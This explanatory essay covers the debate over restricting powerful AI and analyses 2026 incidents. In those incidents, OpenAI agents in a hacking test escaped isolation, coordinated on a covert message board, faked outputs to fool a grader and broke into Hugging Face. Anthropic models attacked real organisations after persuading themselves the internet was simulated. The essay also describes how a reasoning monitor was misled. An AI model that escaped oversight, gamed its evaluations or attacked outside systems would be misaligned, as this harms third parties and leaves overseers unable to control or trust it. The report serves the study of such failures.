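The most serious conflict is over who may use powerful models. Some people want governments to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Governments could, for example, require a license to release a model or forbid developers to publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them.

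The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that AI is a poor candidate for nuclear-style controls. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. The main techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to keep tightening its rules, first on open models, then on paid access, and eventually perhaps on researchers' movements. It might still fail once somebody found a cheaper way to train a model.

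In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that many defenses against superintelligence concentrate power in companies and governments. Anyone who considers concentrated power one of the main mundane risks would see these defenses as making that risk worse. Narayanan also thinks that controls make shocks more sudden. If only three companies have a model that can break into hospital computers, most hospitals won't prepare for it, and a single leak would then give every criminal that ability at once.

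They suggest that governments instead pay people who find security flaws, check orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and help schools, hospitals and power companies test their own systems with AI. These measures would also help against attackers who had never used AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) takes the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously, but agrees that arms control rules fit AI badly, because they were designed for separate technologies and a few known actors, while AI's risks come from the way capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact.

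People who favor restrictions object that resilience will come too late. A hospital that still runs ten-year-old software won't replace it in the months before criminals get a new model. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, argues that AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and that nobody can prepare defenses against an unknown attack.

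The AI Futures Project objects that defensive AI can protect a country against criminals, but there may be no defense if the defender's AI is misaligned too. It also denies that restrictions have to favor big companies. The measures it wants would mainly bind the largest developers or consist of treaties between governments, and it thinks they would reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of misalignment.

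Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that spreading open models helps society if AI is a normal technology but might release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. Which policy is right depends partly on how dangerous AI will become, so more civil debate can't settle the disagreement.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with opponents of restriction that permanent restrictions won't work, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. But she thinks they are wrong to stop there, since the danger remains. She would use the time in between, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defenses.

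Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals need ten months to repair them, and criminals will have an equally good model six months after the company finishes its own. If the company releases the model to everyone immediately, criminals can attack for ten months before the repairs are complete. If it gives only the hospitals access during the six-month buffer, the period of danger falls to four months. Restricting access helps in this example only if hospitals use the time to become more resilient. If nobody gives them the model or the money to use it, the restriction merely delays the ten months of danger.

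Kapoor and Narayanan's view is close to this one. They accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders a head start. They mainly object to relying on restriction alone.

### The summer of Mythos

In 2026 the United States tried some of these restrictions. Anthropic's model Mythos had proved very good at finding flaws in software, and on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), the order praised the government's refusal to burden the industry with rules, then gave the National Security Agency and other security bodies authority to review models before release. Lawfare reports that the administration then banned worldwide access to Mythos and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. Officials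 lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by asking whether it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, whether it restricts people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The bans seem to meet all three criteria. A review before release is much milder, and they had said that rumored plans for voluntary testing might do some good.

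The bans also had some of the drawbacks that critics of restriction had predicted. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says the bans showed other countries that the United States could cut off their access at will, which may lead them to choose Chinese AI instead. It also warns that a government could use safety measures as leverage over companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, warns that concern about the newest models may draw attention away from basic security, such as proper logins, protection against fraudulent emails and checks on the software that organizations buy.

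RUSI's complaint is more precise than most versions of the distraction claim, because the same few security officials may well be responsible for both jobs. But the conflict it describes is between two ways of dealing with the same danger, not between mundane and dramatic risks. Officials restricted Mythos because they feared cyberattacks by people, which cause ordinary harm to hospitals and banks. Someone who cared only about present harms would still have had to choose between the two approaches.

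### Agreement without shared reasons

Several academics have tried to end the dispute. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued that it was a mistake to divide near-term from long-term concerns. Research that makes AI systems more reliable and easier to understand is useful for both, and the rules that governments make for today's systems will shape what they can do about later ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who had found that the two labels mixed several meanings, wanted researchers to say exactly what they were concerned about instead of using the labels.

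Stix and Maas made the most practical suggestion, which was to seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for people agreeing on what to do without agreeing why. Countries adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without agreeing on whether rights come from God, nature or custom. Similarly, someone who worries that chatbots give bad medical advice and someone who worries that an AI agent might escape can both support a bill requiring incident reports.

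*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* says that AI's present harms may magnify other existential risks, which gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about those harms. But someone who supports action on bias only because it might reduce the risk of extinction will lose interest if it turns out not to.

In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed assessing particular risks separately from the politics of risk. Whether AI could help someone engineer a plague is a question about biology and software, separate from whether OpenAI gains from talking about it, which is a question about power. They warned that if the two camps keep fighting, society may manage neither kind of risk.

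These proposals work best where the remedies already overlap. They can't be used to decide whether a company should publish the weights of a powerful model, because the reasons people disagree about lead to opposite policies on that question. Agreement doesn't guarantee action either. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that both sides already support transparency, audits and legal protection for independent safety researchers, but the federal government hasn't yet taken concrete action on any of them. They blame a political system that gives people too many chances to block a decision, which hinders laws on biased software as much as laws on superintelligence.

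## Whether the AI break-ins of 2026 were mundane or dramatic

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organizations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Some critics of AI doom predictions consider this ordinary negligence, while some people who fear an AI takeover consider it an early case of humans losing control of AI. Both companies described the events in detail, so people who think mundane and dramatic risks are separate can try to classify them.

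### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software inside an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards that protect its customers. The agents were not allowed to go online and were supposed to work independently.

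OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when agents in training discovered that they could leave one another notes in a service meant for downloading software. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but by July 8 an agent stuck on its task had set up a new message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13 to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

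The agents were trying to pass the test. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic grader would reject an answer found by cheating. The agents most often said they joined the attack to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

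Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud company, and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

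OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, one team saw an agent using the first message board and agents going online without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents then overloaded the download service, which crashed on July 4. The people in charge of the response didn't know the message board existed, and the tests resumed after the repair. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents had done it.

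OpenAI concluded that the incident was a "warning shot" and that models like these now make a loss of control possible. It admitted that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. For the most severe alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three incidents on July 30, and in September the company added a fourth, from January. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

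| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
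| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

The package was online for about an hour before the public repository's security systems removed it. In July Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed a break-in.

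At first Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that everything was a simulation. By the end of August, TechSpot reports, the company was still blaming a "failure of operational security" but also admitted that its models weren't "perfectly aligned". In September Anthropic called the models' behavior misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

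Mythos 5 worried the company most. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address. Getting an email address seemed to require a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, but it eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for a number.

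Anthropic's researchers tested how much the model's stated belief mattered by restarting it from various points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often mentioned possible harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

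Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also found recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. These experiments are better evidence than the model's own explanations because they show what it did when the facts changed. They don't show where the bias came from, and Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

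### Would either cause have been enough?

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if its partner had isolated the tests from the internet as intended. But the models' conduct also mattered. Mythos 5 could have stopped when it noticed that it might be about to attack real people, and then nobody would have installed its package.

Better isolation of tests and better conduct by models each reduce the danger. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models about 30 percent. At those rates, a company that accidentally left ten such tests open to the internet should expect eight harmful runs with Mythos 5 and three with either newer model. Finding and closing five of the openings beforehand would halve those numbers. Anthropic warns that the rates may be different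 outside a simulation.

Negligence alone might still have caused some harm. Anthropic had told its models to attack something and had wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real. Even a careful model might have broken into one machine before realizing the mistake. The internal research model did stop when it realized, but by then it had compromised a company. When Anthropic's researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

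Misconfigured tests weren't the whole problem, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved when it was given internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model took a series of unauthorized actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. The testers had chosen to run it without its usual safeguards against hacking, so this isn't evidence about how the model treats ordinary customers.

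The two causes are harder to separate in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. So the agents' misconduct created the opening, whereas Claude had found one already there. OpenAI was negligent mostly in failing to watch the tests and act on the warnings. The breach had several causes, like the disasters that Perrow studied, but it wasn't a normal accident in his sense because people had seen the trouble coming.

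Some of the misconduct also resulted from human mistakes. During training, agents learned to look for weaknesses in their environment when their tools didn't work, and OpenAI's system sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent whose task was to recreate a program stole the original, handed it in and received a high score. The test then gave agents a strong reason to cheat. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

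Rewarding an agent for cheating is a mundane error, like paying a police force to reduce complaints. But it can produce an agent that keeps cheating where nobody intended, which is the kind of behavior that worries people who fear an AI takeover. This cause of the incidents therefore belongs under both negligence and misalignment.

### A bridge that looks for a way out

Timnit Gebru objects to the idea that models "went rogue". In a Wired interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, she asks, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls, she says, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. Yann LeCun likewise blamed the people who designed OpenAI's test environment. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

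Gebru is right that the companies should answer for the damage. An AI agent can't pay compensation or lose its license, and the companies chose to run these tests without their usual safeguards. Anthropic even wrote in its July report that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

It may be hard to hold anyone to account in court, though. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said publicly that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A negligence claim wouldn't require malice, and in August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena.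 But the case still resembles the problem Ryan Calo described in 2015, in which there are victims but no perpetrators.

Knowing who is to blame doesn't tell us how dangerous the system is. A zookeeper who leaves a cage open is to blame whether a tortoise or a tiger walks out, but the visitors need to know which it was. Engineers also ask how a failed bridge behaved. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had largely followed accepted practice. Engineers had to study how the deck moved in the wind to build a safer bridge, and they could not have learned that by finding someone to blame.

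The comparison is also weak because a bridge doesn't try a second route when the first one fails. OpenAI's agents lost their message board when staff rebuilt the download service, and within days the agents had made another. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. People can disagree about whether that counts as a decision, but a security engineer who ignored this behavior would build the wrong defenses.

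Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even though they don't fully control them. That seems right. An employer may have to pay for damage an employee causes by disobeying instructions, and the employer's liability doesn't imply that the employee obeyed.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

The bridge comparison doesn't say how much effort people should put into studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that does, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary limits such as ignorance, carelessness and selfishness, in groups as well as individuals:

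1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. They already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If they can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.
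6. Therefore there is little need to spend much on studying them.

The break-ins show why the argument that AI's real dangers are mundane is attractive. People can see without a theory of superintelligence that a hacking test shouldn't have an open internet connection, and that someone should respond when agents go online without permission. Hospitals and banks already have good reasons to look for mistakes like these in their own systems.

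The fifth premise is the weak one. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may have to study the worst scenarios to learn which frailties matter, and the investigations support this point. OpenAI searched its records for misaligned conduct and learned that its training had rewarded dangerous behavior. Until the incidents, Anthropic had not thought to run a hacking test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no proper solution. Both failings were human, but a general campaign against carelessness would probably have missed them.

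The first premise may not always hold either. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each behave sensibly but whose separate discoveries are dangerous in combination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly combined a weakness in another company's software with passwords that users had left exposed. One could still call each of these a human failing, but that would make the premise trivial.

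People may also be unable to overcome some of their frailties. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Reading one every ten seconds would take nearly five 40-hour weeks, but the agents went from finding exposed passwords to running code on Hugging Face's servers in about a day. More conscientious staff would still have needed software to keep up.

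### Making people watch

Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, thinks the solution is to "make people watch what they're doing", as with airlines, pharmacists and power plants. Gyges argues that what people call rogue AIs are only AIs that someone wasn't paying attention to, and that people can unplug them. Gyges adds that the agents had instructions to hack something and hacked the wrong thing, "which is a reasonable mistake".

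A lot of evidence supports the argument that the real dangers are mundane. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, running models with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent resisting when staff began stopping the tests on July 19.

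But OpenAI's staff did see some of what was happening in May and June. They didn't recognize what it meant, and those who understood part of the problem didn't tell those who were fixing another part. So supervision requires knowing what to look for and having the authority to stop it, as well as paying attention.

A model can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested its new monitoring software on the records of its incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so a sincere or half-sincere mistake can apparently fool a monitor as well as a lie can. A company that uses several kinds of monitor should be safer than one that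 relies on the model's explanations.

"A reasonable mistake" describes only some of the cases. It fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since the model was much less likely to continue its attack when Anthropic's researchers added hints that nobody had authorized it. The description is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, where one agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and that its instructions didn't mention Hugging Face. That agent paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it accepted as authorization.

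Gyges also notes that no big incident occurred between July and late November. That is encouraging, but the period is short, and OpenAI had paused some of its training for part of it. Companies that have just had a public scandal are also likely to be unusually careful. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

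### How close this was to losing control

Some people saw the breach as the beginning of something worse. On July 23, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the breach as an example. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the breach with Greenblatt, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

Their best evidence is how the agents behaved as a group. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the others. This resembles instrumental convergence, and it came from pursuing a better test score, without the drive to dominate that Zador and LeCun said AI would lack.

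The agents also tried to hide their cheating. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes they saw were obvious tests of the method, and the agents mostly seemed to want to fool the grader, and rarely humans. But the same method of faking records would work on a human reader if an agent ever had a reason to deceive one.

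Other details make the group look less formidable. Agents got in one another's way and complained about it on the message board. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The effort was based on a false belief about the grader.

The Hugging Face breach was mundane by some of the six contrasts in "dramatic or mundane" and dramatic by others. It was mundane in that it actually happened, the damage was mostly repairable, and human negligence played a large part. But the agents pursued an aim that OpenAI hadn't given them, and they escaped and cooperated as machines do in films. Anthropic's incidents were more mundane. Each run involved a single model working on the task it had been given, and the models reached the internet through a connection that people had left open. Still, Anthropic judged the incidents to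 be misalignment.

None of these incidents came near a catastrophe. The known harm was stolen credentials, copied data and code, some deleted records, and a lot of work for the victims. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and it doesn't expect this behavior in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. When it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though most of those transcripts probably didn't combine a hacking task with an open connection.

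We also can't infer the probability of a takeover from these incidents. Breaking into a company's servers might be one step toward a takeover, but many more would be required, including keeping control after people found out. Philip Ball was right to want more than this break-in from anyone predicting extinction. But the incidents do show that AI agents sometimes do things their makers didn't intend, so people who dismissed that part of the scenario as science fiction will now have to argue against the later steps instead.
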